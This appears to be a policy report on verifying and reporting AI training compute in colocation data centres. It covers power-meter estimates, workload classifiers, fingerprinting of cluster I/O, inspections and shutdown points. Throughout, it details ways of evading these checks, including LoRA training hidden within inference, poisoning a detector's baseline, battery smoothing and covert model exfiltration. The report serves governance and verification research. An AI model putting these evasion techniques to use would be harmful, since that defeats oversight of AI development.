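| Tenant 3 | 10 MW | 7,100 | 2.2 × 10^25 | Business servers, no AI chips |

These meters keep the authority from counting three unrelated companies as one, but they don't show what any tenant has installed. According to the formula, Tenant 3's business servers did twice as much computation as the European threshold. If Tenant 1 spent the 90 days serving a finished model to users, its meter might still read close to 60 MW.

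Even for a tenant that openly trains models, converting electricity use into FLOP gives only a rough estimate. If Tenant 1 has H100s and achieves 30% utilisation, it performs 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. With chips as efficient as those at Abilene, 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, the same 60 MW would yield about 5.7 × 10^26, nearly six times as much. Knowing the chip model removes much of this uncertainty. Utilisation is harder to estimate from outside, because a chip that is waiting for data still draws power.

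*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much hidden computation is consistent with a power trace. Such a limit would be valuable because the authority wouldn't need to know what the chips were doing. But *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes total energy as only a weak constraint on an operator who wants to deceive. In case C, for example, five per cent of the building's computing load is 5 MW, which is enough power for about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. A small error in the estimate of legitimate use could therefore conceal a run above the European threshold.

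### The compute provider's records

A data-centre tenant knows much more about its machines than the landlord does. Heim and colleagues sort a compute provider's records into levels. Billing records show which hardware a customer reserved and for how many hours, and are hard for the customer to falsify. Cluster records cover power use and traffic between machines. Records from individual machines can include how busy the chips and memory are, although not every provider collects these. Providers normally don't keep or inspect the customer's code and data.

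Billing records alone give an upper limit on a run's compute. A customer that rents all of Tenant 2's 21,400 chips for 90 days has about 46 million chip-hours. That amounts to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 100% utilisation, which no real run achieves, or 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 40%. The upper limit is above the American thresholds but the likely total is below them, so billing records can't show whether the customer should have reported the run. Counters on the chips that record executed instructions could show this.

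Network records help establish which machines worked together. Heavy traffic between two machines suggests that they shared a job, and data entering and leaving the cluster may show whether machines elsewhere took part. Six commercial providers interviewed by Heim and colleagues in 2023 and 2024 indicated that they often already collect such data to improve their services.

These records don't give the size of a particular model's training run, because the customer may have divided its chip-hours among several models. In cases A and B, and for Tenant 1 in case C, no independent company has these records.

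### The developer's records

The developer has the code, the training data, the job logs and the copies of the model saved during training. With these, it can add up the computation used by a run that moved between sites and exclude the safety tests that the European Commission doesn't count. It can answer every question in the table, but could also omit a run.

Saved copies of the model let a verifier check some of the developer's claims. The verifier could load one, repeat the next stretch of training on the same data and compare the result with the next saved copy. A match would be good evidence that the developer did the work it described, but would not show whether it also did work it did not report.

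*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to address this that it calls compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier checks the entries, for example by re-running some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

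Tenant 1's chips provide about 93 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million at 40% utilisation. If the verifier can confirm what the chips did for a quarter of their chip-hours, too few remain for a hidden run of that size. To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP, it would have to confirm about 92%. A developer with a million H100-equivalents would have to account for about 97% of its chip-hours to rule out even a run of 10^26 FLOP. The method is therefore most practical for clusters not much larger than a run at the threshold requires, and many colocation tenants have clusters of that size. The verifier should assume high utilisation, because an efficient hidden run needs fewer chip-hours.

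The calculation also depends on the number of chips, a figure the developer supplies. The landlord's power meter, though crude, can help check it. If Tenant 1 declared only 30,000 H100s, its 60 MW would work out to 2 kW per chip, well above what an H100 and its share of the server need. The landlord wouldn't know what the extra power was for, but the authority could ask about the discrepancy.

### Telling training from inference

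The power meter, billing records and chip count do not show whether the machines are training. Researchers have tried to distinguish training from inference using physical differences between them. In each training step, the chips run data through the model, work backwards to calculate corrections and update the parameters. Inference involves only the first of these. In a large cluster, the chips also stop to exchange results at each training step, so their power use rises and falls together.

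Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that providers could probably detect large-scale training. They cited a classifier that recognised AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. But they cautioned that researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and that a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer. Four tests from 2026 are closer to what an authority would need, because three measure how well training can be hidden on real chips and the fourth simulates a whole facility.

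*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips supply without slowing down, such as power and memory use, to detect hidden training. The data covered 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised as something else, along with 40 inference workloads and 19 unrelated to machine learning. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that mean accuracy was 98.2% across twenty kinds of disguise but fell to 42.6% for the hardest. That disguise used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and mixed its brief updates into long stretches of inference.

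A compute provider with access to its machines could collect these readings, but whoever controls the software that takes them can invent them or replay old ones. An honest cloud company checking a customer could largely avoid this problem by collecting the readings itself, but an authority checking Tenant 1 would be relying on Tenant 1's software.

Gargiulo and Kulp measured power with a current probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, rather than through software. They recorded 930 five-second samples of ordinary work, covering seventeen language models and twenty-five other programs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69%. For each disguise, they tested a classifier trained on the other three. It detected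 at least 99% of training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88% under the fourth, diluted LoRA, depending on the model. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%.

A detector can learn what the declared work looks like and flag anything else, without having to learn what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in inference, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

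The detector depends on an original recording of the tenant's normal work that contains no hidden training. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm's threshold, the detector stopped catching one form of hidden training altogether, and nothing alerted the verifier. A tenant could cause this by secretly training while the verifier makes the recording. The experiment also used a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a trillion-parameter model.

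**Metering the whole facility** is the most important test for landlords, who can't put a probe inside a tenant's server. Kimpson and colleagues looked for signs of training in a data centre's total power use. Each training step takes about a second, and power rises and falls with it. This rhythm drifts as machines slow down or heat up, and their method tracks it over five minutes. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods when the main job was inference.

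At that rate, an innocent facility would set off about three alarms a day, so the researchers also combined the results over 24 hours. They then caught 87% of runs that used their most effective disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. The disguise varied the amount of work in each step. In a small experiment, training an equally good model this way took 93% more computation.

The landlord's existing meters are too slow for this method, which needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. A five-minute average, like the one in Thapliyal's example, covers about 300 training steps and smooths away their rhythm. The landlord would have to install faster meters or, if its equipment already takes fast readings, store those readings and not just the averages.

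In case C, even a faster meter on the whole building would not show the authority whether one of Tenant 2's customers was training. The simulated method could detect a run that used only a fifth of the load, so it would probably detect Tenant 1's, but Tenant 1 trains openly. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that the rhythm alone doesn't show which run it came from or how large the run was. Each tenant would need its own fast meter, and Tenant 2's would still not identify the customer.

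Some work other than training also draws power in a regular rhythm, such as processing a large batch of documents with a finished model. A battery between the chips and the meter could hide a training run by smoothing the power draw, and operators may install such batteries anyway to protect the grid. Putting the meter on the chips' side of the battery solves this, but in a shared building that spot may be inside the tenant's hall.

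Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that classifying work from power use was "likely difficult" when a state was trying to deceive the verifier, though temporary access to the code would make it easier. The newer results are more encouraging, but they come from single chips and simulations, and no one appears to have published a test on a large working cluster. For now, a classifier's output justifies asking a tenant questions but not penalising it.

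### Recording what leaves the cluster

Another approach is to monitor the results of the computation, since outsiders may never observe the computation itself. A company that secretly trains a model usually wants to move it out of the data centre or sell access to it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster through its outside connection.

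Their device would sit on that connection and calculate hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data behind it. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the cluster's operator would store the original data. Later, the verifier could pick some of the hashes and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would repeat the declared work and check that the output was the same. If an operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

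The device would also overwrite unused parts of each message and send messages on a fixed schedule, because an operator could otherwise hide information in those parts or in the timing. Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. Passive splitters in the optical fibre would let each side observe what the other's equipment sent.

The operator has to store the data. A 100 Gbit/s link running at full capacity in one direction carries about 97 million gigabytes in 90 days, but Cankaya and colleagues expect storage to be a negligible part of a modern data centre's costs.

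The proposal doesn't prevent hidden computation, so a developer could secretly train a model and use it inside the same cluster. An operator could also hide information in a model's ordinary answers by slightly changing its choice of words. In the worst case the researchers consider, a cluster of 200,000 chips could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. They suggest ways to reduce this leakage, but nobody has yet demonstrated the whole device on real hardware.

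The connection also has to be the only link out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues assume that somebody monitors the building for other links, and they consider a cluster run by a single operator. In leased data centres, who controls the connection varies.

| Case | Who controls the cluster's outside connection | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A: owned campus | Developer | It also controls every other cable on the site |
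| B: building leased whole | Usually the tenant | The landlord may control the rooms where cables enter |
| C: multi-tenant colocation | Each tenant, often over cables from the landlord | Tenants can connect to each other inside the building |
| D: landlord, cloud, developer | Cloud company | Many customers may share the connection |

In case C, each tenant's hall would need a device on every cable that leaves it, including those to neighbouring halls. A device placed where the building's cables meet the outside world would miss a finished model that Tenant 1 sent to Tenant 2 over a cross-connect. The landlord's cabling plans would be a good starting point for finding the cables, and its guards would be in the best position to notice someone carrying out a box of drives.

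In case D, the cloud company could install the device, but its customers might encrypt their traffic. The device can hash encrypted data, provided somebody keeps the keys and the original content for later checks. The cloud company has neither, so a rule would have to require the customer to keep them. The rule would also have to require that each customer's traffic be kept separate, or a check on one developer could expose the data of hundreds of unrelated companies.

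### What outsiders can see

Researchers and foreign governments usually have none of these records and must rely on sales figures, permits and satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or about 78%, to the companies that own them, but only 15% to particular sites. The site search covered only large, visible facilities, so a more thorough one would find more. Still, a gap would be expected where companies lease their buildings, because a sales record identifies the buyer but not necessarily the building where the chips are installed.

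Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner at all.

Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 MW and cooling plant that looks too large for its building. At a tenth of that size, the equipment resembles what hospitals and hotels have on their roofs. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite detection weakens below about 10 MW, largely because one small classifier test found every data centre above that level but missed all four below it. Four misses are too few to establish an exact limit, and intelligence agencies may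 be able to detect smaller sites.

Ten thousand H100s could perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, three times the European threshold. They would need most of a year to reach 10^26 FLOP. Satellites are therefore reasonably well suited to finding separate sites that could exceed the American thresholds, but they may miss some that could exceed the European one.

Colocation makes the 10 MW limit largely irrelevant. The building in case C uses ten times as much, so anyone with satellite images could find it, and nobody needs to hide it. A tenant with 3,250 H100s, enough to pass the European threshold in 90 days, would add less than 5 MW to a load that outsiders already expect. The electricity company can't identify the tenant's share either if it bills the landlord for the whole building. Even at a separate site, a steady 10 MW load could belong to a bitcoin mine, a paper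 mill or a large hospital.

Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to spread training over many small sites. Like the chip register that the Future of Life Institute proposed, this suits colocation because it doesn't rely on the landlord to count chips. An authority would still need to connect the buyer to the building, and the landlord's lease is usually the simplest document for this. But if a lender's financing vehicle owns the chips, the building lease will name the tenant that runs them, so the authority would also need the equipment lease.

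## Inspecting and monitoring hardware in a shared building

Once an authority knows which building houses a developer's chips, it can ask to see them. The most detailed inspection plans come from researchers who study treaties between rival governments. These plans are designed for inspectors who might face a state with billions of dollars to spend on deception, so some of the precautions are stricter than a domestic reporting rule needs. The plans also tend to assign tasks to "the data center operator". In a shared building, that could mean the landlord or any of the tenants, and each controls access to different areas.

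### Three designs

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a verifier must check both that AI chips are used as declared, for permitted purposes, and that there are no undeclared uses in known data centres or at hidden sites. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks. Each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance alone, so a cheat who defeated one would still have to defeat the others. The last column of the table applies these layers to case C, the building with three tenants.

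| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Whose help it needs in case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | Unsolved technical problems, suppliers that one side may not trust | The tenant with the chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware beside each chip | The tenant with the chips |
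| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors estimate the total work, and trusted machines repeat some of it | Needs separate clusters that both sides trust | The tenant, and the landlord for power equipment |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people are in on the secret, and how loyal they are | Staff of the tenant and landlord |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Depends on how well people lie | Staff of the tenant and landlord |
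| National intelligence | Agencies collect their own evidence | Hard for third parties to check | Nobody on the site |

Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the three technical layers until research has advanced a good deal. The layers that rely on people need little preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear. A shared building may help these layers, because the guards and technicians who see Tenant 1's deliveries and repairs in case C work for the landlord, whereas a developer on its own campus employs or hires nearly everyone who enters. But these workers know little about the jobs on the machines, and a confidentiality clause in the lease could discourage them from speaking.

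The catalogue by Scher and Thiergart has 37 entries for locating AI chips and 34 for checking how they are used, with estimates of how long each would take to develop. Its main lesson is that physical access can often substitute for immature technology. Inspectors could start counting chips within a year, while secure devices attached to each chip would take two to five years. The estimates assume a political effort like the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them.

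The catalogue defines a data centre as a building, or part of one, that mainly houses computers, so Tenant 1's hall is itself a data centre. Its operator is whoever is responsible for it, but the tasks the catalogue gives to operators would be split between two companies. Only Tenant 1 can register its chips and keep a log of their work. The landlord would have to help protect the building against theft, and might be the only company able to disconnect the hall.

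*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines many of these mechanisms in a draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility and open to continuous on-site checks. Governments would give an international technical body a register of these chips, update it every 90 days, and announce any planned move 14 days ahead.

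Under this treaty, companies could keep their chips. Large data centres would stay where they are, in private ownership, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

The treaty counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, even if no cable connects them. One of its examples is three servers with eight H100s each in the same building. Read literally, this definition means that three colocation tenants with one such server each would together have a cluster that their government must declare. None of the tenants would know about the other two, and the landlord would know about all three but not necessarily what was in their servers. The Commerce Department's cluster rule had the opposite fault, and excluded 64,300 chips in case C because they were in two unconnected halls.

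### Checking a declared run

Suppose Tenant 1 declares its run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and an inspector wants to check the declaration. The draft treaty would ban this run, which passes 10^24 FLOP in about 16 hours, but the same verification methods could support a rule that only requires reporting.

The inspector can start by checking that Tenant 1 has the 42,900 H100s it claims, in about 5,400 servers. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking a random sample of chips against a register of unique identifiers. If one per cent of the declared chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of revealing it. A determined cheat could get around ordinary serial numbers, so a government checking a rival would want chips that can prove their identity with a secret key. Between visits, cameras pointed at the racks would show whether anyone had added, removed or altered machines.

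Inspecting a sample of declared chips can't reveal undeclared ones. Comparing the declared number of chips with the hall's power use could, but Scher and Thiergart warn that this is difficult if the hall mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and other computers.

The most informative check on the run itself is to repeat short stretches of it on a cluster that both sides trust, as described earlier. A developer could try to evade this check by presenting one large run as several small ones. Scher and Thiergart would therefore require every run to start from random parameters that the verifier can regenerate. If a run secretly continued an old one, its starting parameters would not match the regenerated ones.

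A developer could also claim that its machines were recomputing (repeating calculations to save memory) when they were training something else. With recomputation, a run declared at 10^25 FLOP may take 1.5 × 10^25 operations on the chips. This gap matters more when the limit is low. To rule out a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP on Tenant 1's chips, the verifier would have to account for more than 99% of their time.

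Re-running also requires access to code and model weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a sufficiently secure trusted cluster would take one to six years to develop.

A tenant that claims not to train large models could accept a simpler check. The tenant would divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group. Connections between groups would be fast enough to carry text answers but too slow for the updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could confirm this layout by looking at cables and network equipment, without reading any code. An isolated group of 128 H100s would need more than six years to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

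This limit would suit a tenant that only answers text queries with finished models. It could hinder permitted work with images or video, and it would prevent Tenant 2 from renting out its whole hall for a training run. Better methods of training over slow connections could also make the limit useless.

### One inspection in two buildings

The comparison below applies these methods to an owned campus (case A) and to Tenant 1's hall in case C. It is based on inference from the designs and ordinary colocation contracts, not on a real inspection.

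| Step | Whose consent, keys and staff in case A | Whose consent, keys and staff in case C | What inspectors may learn about neighbours in case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the site | Developer | Landlord, at Tenant 1's request or under a legal power | Who they are and who visits them |
| Count the chips | Developer | Tenant 1 | Nothing, unless inspectors need to see other halls |
| Trace the cables | Developer | Tenant 1 inside its hall, the landlord outside it | Which companies connect to each other |
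| Install cameras and sensors | Developer | Tenant 1 in its hall, the landlord in power rooms and at the loading dock | Deliveries, staff movements and power use |
| Check logs and repeat work | Developer | Tenant 1 | Nothing |

On the owned campus, one company can agree to the whole inspection or obstruct it. In case C, Tenant 1 can't order the landlord's guards to admit inspectors, and the landlord may have no right to open Tenant 1's hall. Asking both takes time and warns more people in advance, which makes a surprise inspection harder. The draft treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of leaving an international airport. If a landlord took two days to approve a visit, most of the surprise would be lost.

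The count is harder in case C if inspectors suspect that the developer has more chips than it declared. The campus owner can consent to inspection of every room on the site, but Tenant 1 can consent only for its own space. Tenant 1 could have a second cluster elsewhere in the building under a subsidiary's name. To rule this out, inspectors would have to enter the halls of companies that are not under suspicion. An authority could avoid most of these visits by first asking the landlord narrow questions, such as whether any other tenant has the same parent company or has recently increased its power use.

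A tap between two of Tenant 1's chips copies only Tenant 1's data, so equipment inside Tenant 1's hall poses little risk to the other tenants. The landlord's cabling plans are more sensitive because they show which tenants do business with each other. Instead of sharing the plans, the landlord could give inspectors a list of the cables that end in Tenant 1's hall and let them follow each one to the other end. The inspectors would still learn whom Tenant 1 is connected to, but they need that information.

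Scher and Thiergart also propose monitoring the entrances through which chips arrive and leave. A camera at a shared loading dock would also record Tenant 3's deliveries, so the checkpoint should be at the door of Tenant 1's hall. Repairs complicate this monitoring because, under the draft treaty, a broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission. A remote-hands technician could therefore no longer remove a failed chip and send it back to the manufacturer.

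The landlord has no part in the last step, but it becomes harder if the developer is a customer of Tenant 2. The developer then has the code, Tenant 2 has the usage records, and other customers may have used the same machines the week before. An inspector walking through the hall would learn almost nothing about who did what.

An audit of Tenant 2's records would be more useful. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes such audits as a way to enforce possible limits on how much computing power cloud companies may supply to restricted customers. The cloud company would calculate each customer's total using the European Commission's hardware-based formula. Cloud companies would probably have to share information to catch a customer that divided its work among them.

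### Switching off one tenant

Under the draft treaty, if the technical body could not get enough assurance about a set of AI chips, their owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. A developer on its own campus can switch off its chips without affecting anyone else. In case C, the effect on others depends on where someone cuts the power.

| Where the cut happens | Who can make it | Who loses service |
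|---|---|---|
| The building's main supply | Landlord | All three tenants |
| The supply to one hall | Landlord, if the halls have separate supplies | One tenant and its customers |
| Individual servers | The tenant, or technicians with access to its hall | Users of those servers |
| One customer's account | Cloud company | That customer |

The landlord can cut power to Tenant 1 alone only if it built the halls with separate supplies. It would also have to disconnect the hall's batteries and generators, or the chips could keep running without the grid. Inspectors can easily check that the hall stays off if it has its own meter. With only a meter for the whole building, they would notice a fall from 100 MW to 40 MW, but they could easily miss a 1 MW tenant that switched itself back on. For individual machines, Scher and Thiergart suggest taking the AI chips out of their racks and stacking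 them on a table in view of a camera.

This affects an important assumption in Koopmanschap and Barten's 2026 taxonomy, which divides enforcing an AI agreement into three problems: stopping violations in monitored facilities (which they call preventing escape), ensuring that new chips go only to monitored facilities, and finding hidden capacity. They expect today's methods to suffice for preventing escape because, if all else fails, the operator can cut power to every chip in a facility from a single point.

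Colocation weakens this argument. Using the main switch against Tenant 1 in case C would also shut down two companies that had done nothing wrong. An authority would be reluctant to do that, and Tenant 1 would know it. This last resort therefore deters less than it would on an owned campus, unless the landlord can isolate each hall.

Colocation has less effect on the other two problems. When new chips are tracked from the factory, the lease matters only at the last step, when someone has to confirm which hall the chips went into. Hidden capacity is harder to notice in a large shared building, but the authority at least knows the building's address.

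Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave out legal and commercial frictions, and they warn that these may become limiting before the technology does. That seems likely in a leased building. Seven of the eight proposals they compare include on-site inspectors, yet none of the policies in their tables gives inspectors a right to enter a building that the developer doesn't control. They also argue that preventing escape remains feasible as the compute threshold falls, because inspectors monitor each chip individually, though costs would rise. A lower threshold in colocation brings in more companies as well as more chips. At the treaty's limit of 16 H100s, one building could contain dozens of tenants to inspect, each with its own contract and keys.

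### Keeping AI chips apart from other computers

As a partial remedy, the draft treaty would have governments try to avoid housing AI chips in the same declared facility as other computers, apart from equipment that supports the AI chips. Scher and colleagues cite the 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which made monitoring easier by barring long-range missiles from space-launch sites.

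One reason to separate AI hardware from other computers is that the other computers interfere with measurement. Sastry and colleagues note that most data centres also host non-AI work, so their owners would have to distinguish the two before reporting anything, and that such monitoring raises privacy concerns. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling, can also look like AI training on a power meter.

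In Case C, about 325 H100s could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation while drawing less than half a megawatt. A five per cent change in the load of Tenant 3's business servers would be enough to hide that draw on the building's meter.

The other reason is enforcement. Scher and Thiergart point out that unplugging a whole data centre would harm people who rely on its other computers. If Tenant 3 ran a hospital's records or a bank's payments, an authority would have good reason to hesitate before shutting down the building.

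Separation would leave some problems of a shared building unsolved, because the proposal separates hardware by type and not by company. Tenant 3 would have to leave case C, but Tenants 1 and 2 could stay, since both have AI chips. Inspectors would still need the landlord's help to visit either of them, and the main switch would still shut down both.

The proposal could increase the number of shared buildings. A university with three eight-chip servers among its ordinary machines has 24 H100s, above the limit of 16, so it might have to move them into a large monitored facility. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too burdensome, because cloud customers already use distant machines. But a facility full of chips that belong to dozens of small owners is a multi-tenant colocation building, with fewer ordinary servers than case C and many more companies.

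Moving existing tenants would be expensive. The treaty gives governments 120 days to consolidate their chips, although according to its notes they may first have to build more data-centre capacity. GlobeSt forecasts several years without vacancies in North America, so Tenant 3 would probably struggle to find another hall within 120 days. The notes also mention that the US government could centralise chips by taking private property and paying compensation. In a leased building, the tenant, the landlord and a lender that owns the chips might all have claims to that compensation.

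A cheaper alternative is to separate the halls instead of the buildings. Each hall with AI chips would have its own locked entrance, power supply, meter and outside network connection, and the tenant would declare every cable running to a neighbour's hall. Tenant 3's load would no longer affect Tenant 1's readings, and the landlord could switch off one without the other. Inspectors would still have to check for undeclared cables running through the walls, so they would need some help from the landlord and perhaps a brief visit to the hall next door. Neither separate halls nor separate buildings would separate Tenant 2's customers from each other.

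Some of this separation already exists for engineering reasons. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) explains that air cooling alone becomes impractical when a rack draws more than about 20 to 30 kW. Three standard H100 servers in one rack draw about 31 kW. Densely packed AI chips therefore need different cooling from business servers, so a landlord is likely to put them in a different hall. A separate meter and supply should add a modest cost in a new hall, but could add a considerable one in an old hall.

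Scher and colleagues say that separation is not strictly necessary, and that changing current practice could be more trouble than monitoring mixed buildings. For existing colocation sites, requiring separate halls seems better, because it addresses both reasons for separation without evicting anyone. A ban on mixed buildings would be easier to justify for new sites where no tenant has signed a lease.

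### Whether chips could report on themselves

Verifiers could rely less on the landlord if the chips could supply the evidence. In chip-based attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement, for example about its identity or the software it has loaded, and a verifier can check the signature remotely. The chip could also prove roughly where it is by replying to servers in known locations, because the delay limits how far it can be from each server. This method is too imprecise to distinguish Tenant 1's hall from Tenant 2's.

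A more ambitious version would put a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save samples of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips it communicates with. It could also require a licence that expires unless a regulator renews it. Scher and Thiergart think that strong devices of this kind would let an authority govern chips without knowing where they are.

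If all of this worked, an authority could identify Tenant 1's chips, check their software and let their licences lapse without the landlord's help. It would still need other ways to find chips that lacked the devices. Attestation also wouldn't show which of Tenant 2's customers had ordered a job, unless Tenant 2 linked its accounts to the chips' records.

Manufacturers could build the features into new chips, but adding devices to existing chips requires physical access, so in case C an inspector or technician would have to work inside Tenant 1's hall. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could install the devices. Routine repairs would be a problem afterwards, because a remote-hands technician who opened the wrong enclosure could destroy a working chip. A lender's vehicle that owned the chips would probably want a say before anyone attached a device that could destroy them. A regulator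 could also abuse the power to disable chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

The technology is not ready for a treaty between rivals. H100s already have a secret key and a Confidential Computing mode that protects the software on a chip from outsiders, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand a state with physical access. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought robust mechanisms were two to five years away. They thought adding them to existing chips could take one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were. In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues still described on-chip mechanisms and tamper-proof enclosures as proposed solutions. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether external devices can cover every chip that lacks built-in security.

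A domestic regulator might not have to wait as long, because a company trying to avoid a reporting duty has far fewer resources than a state. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that less secure but possibly workable versions could be available within months. But owners could decline to install the necessary updates, so the regulator would still need to know where the chips were and be able to inspect them.

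Scher and colleagues conclude that, under the treaty they propose, governments would probably have to monitor chips continuously on site or keep them switched off until the technology matures. A tenant paying for 60 MW of capacity would much rather host inspectors than switch off its chips. It can give them a desk in its own hall, but they would need the landlord's permission to enter the site every day.

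## Dividing the duties between landlord and tenant

Lawmakers who want landlords to help with reporting can draw on American export guidance and European energy law, which already call for information from both the company that runs a data centre and the companies with machines inside it. Neither concerns training runs, but both give a fair idea of what a landlord can truthfully state and what information it needs from its tenants.

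### What chip suppliers should ask a data centre

On 13 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which advises chip suppliers on how to stop intermediaries from diverting advanced AI chips to China and other restricted destinations. Its checks include a written attestation from the data centre that will house the chips, affirming that the end user (the company that will use the chips) may operate there and that the site can run the servers. BIS also recommends that suppliers visit the site or have independent auditors confirm the attestation.

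A colocation landlord could honestly sign both statements without knowing how many chips the tenant has ordered. In case C, it knows that Tenant 1 has a lease and that Tenant 1's hall has 60 MW of power and cooling. The attestation would expose a shell company that ordered 40,000 chips for a building where it had no lease or where the power supply was too small, but not a real tenant that planned to let a prohibited customer use the chips.

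BIS recommends extra scrutiny of data centres that can run 10 MW or more of AI servers, because they could give a restricted customer access to a large number of chips. The threshold applies to the whole data centre, so a supplier would have reason to look closely at every customer in a 100 MW colocation building, even one that rents only a few racks.

Another warning sign for suppliers is a customer that is "co-located with" a company on a government screening list, or that has a similar address. This sign is unreliable in a colocation building, where all the tenants have the same street address and one listed tenant could make suppliers suspicious of the rest. Asking for the hall as well as the address would reduce these false alarms.

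The guidance also states that a company may need a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will train AI models for customers based in China or certain other countries, and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This applies to exporting the chips, transferring them to a new user, and any support or contract work by a US person. As in the cloud rule, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and disregarding evidence is no excuse, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. BIS adds that exporters and companies that transfer chips may not "self-blind", meaning deliberately avoid information so as not to need a licence.

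A US landlord's lease could arguably count as support, and Morrison Foerster gives data centres as an example of companies that might support an adversary's training. Although the warning about self-blinding does not mention landlords, a landlord that received credible evidence of a prohibited use would therefore be unwise to ignore it. The guidance does not call for landlords to examine their tenants' code.

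All of this guidance concerns export diversion and is not binding, although BIS may treat poor diligence as an aggravating factor when enforcing the export rules. The attestation contains no information about training runs, and the supplier that receives it has no duty to send it to BIS. An American developer could train the world's largest model for ordinary commercial use, and this guidance would not put it in any register.

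### What European landlords report

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* sets out the energy reports that data-centre operators in the EU must file. It defines a "colocation" data centre as one where customers install and manage their own networks, servers and storage, and the operator sells them space, security, network access, power and cooling. In a "co-hosting" data centre, the operator also supplies the servers. An "enterprise" data centre serves only the company that operates it.

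Tenant 2 in case C is a colocation customer under these definitions, because it runs its own servers in another company's building. The developers that rent those servers do not appear in the report. Chips that belong to a lender's vehicle are harder to classify, because a colocation customer "owns and manages" its equipment, but here the vehicle owns the chips and the tenant manages them.

The operator of any data centre with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment must report to a European database every year. The report includes the names of the site's owner and operator, and the site's location, type, installed computing power in kilowatts, total energy use and the share of that energy used for computing. It does not include tenants' names or the number of AI chips, and tenants have no duty to report.

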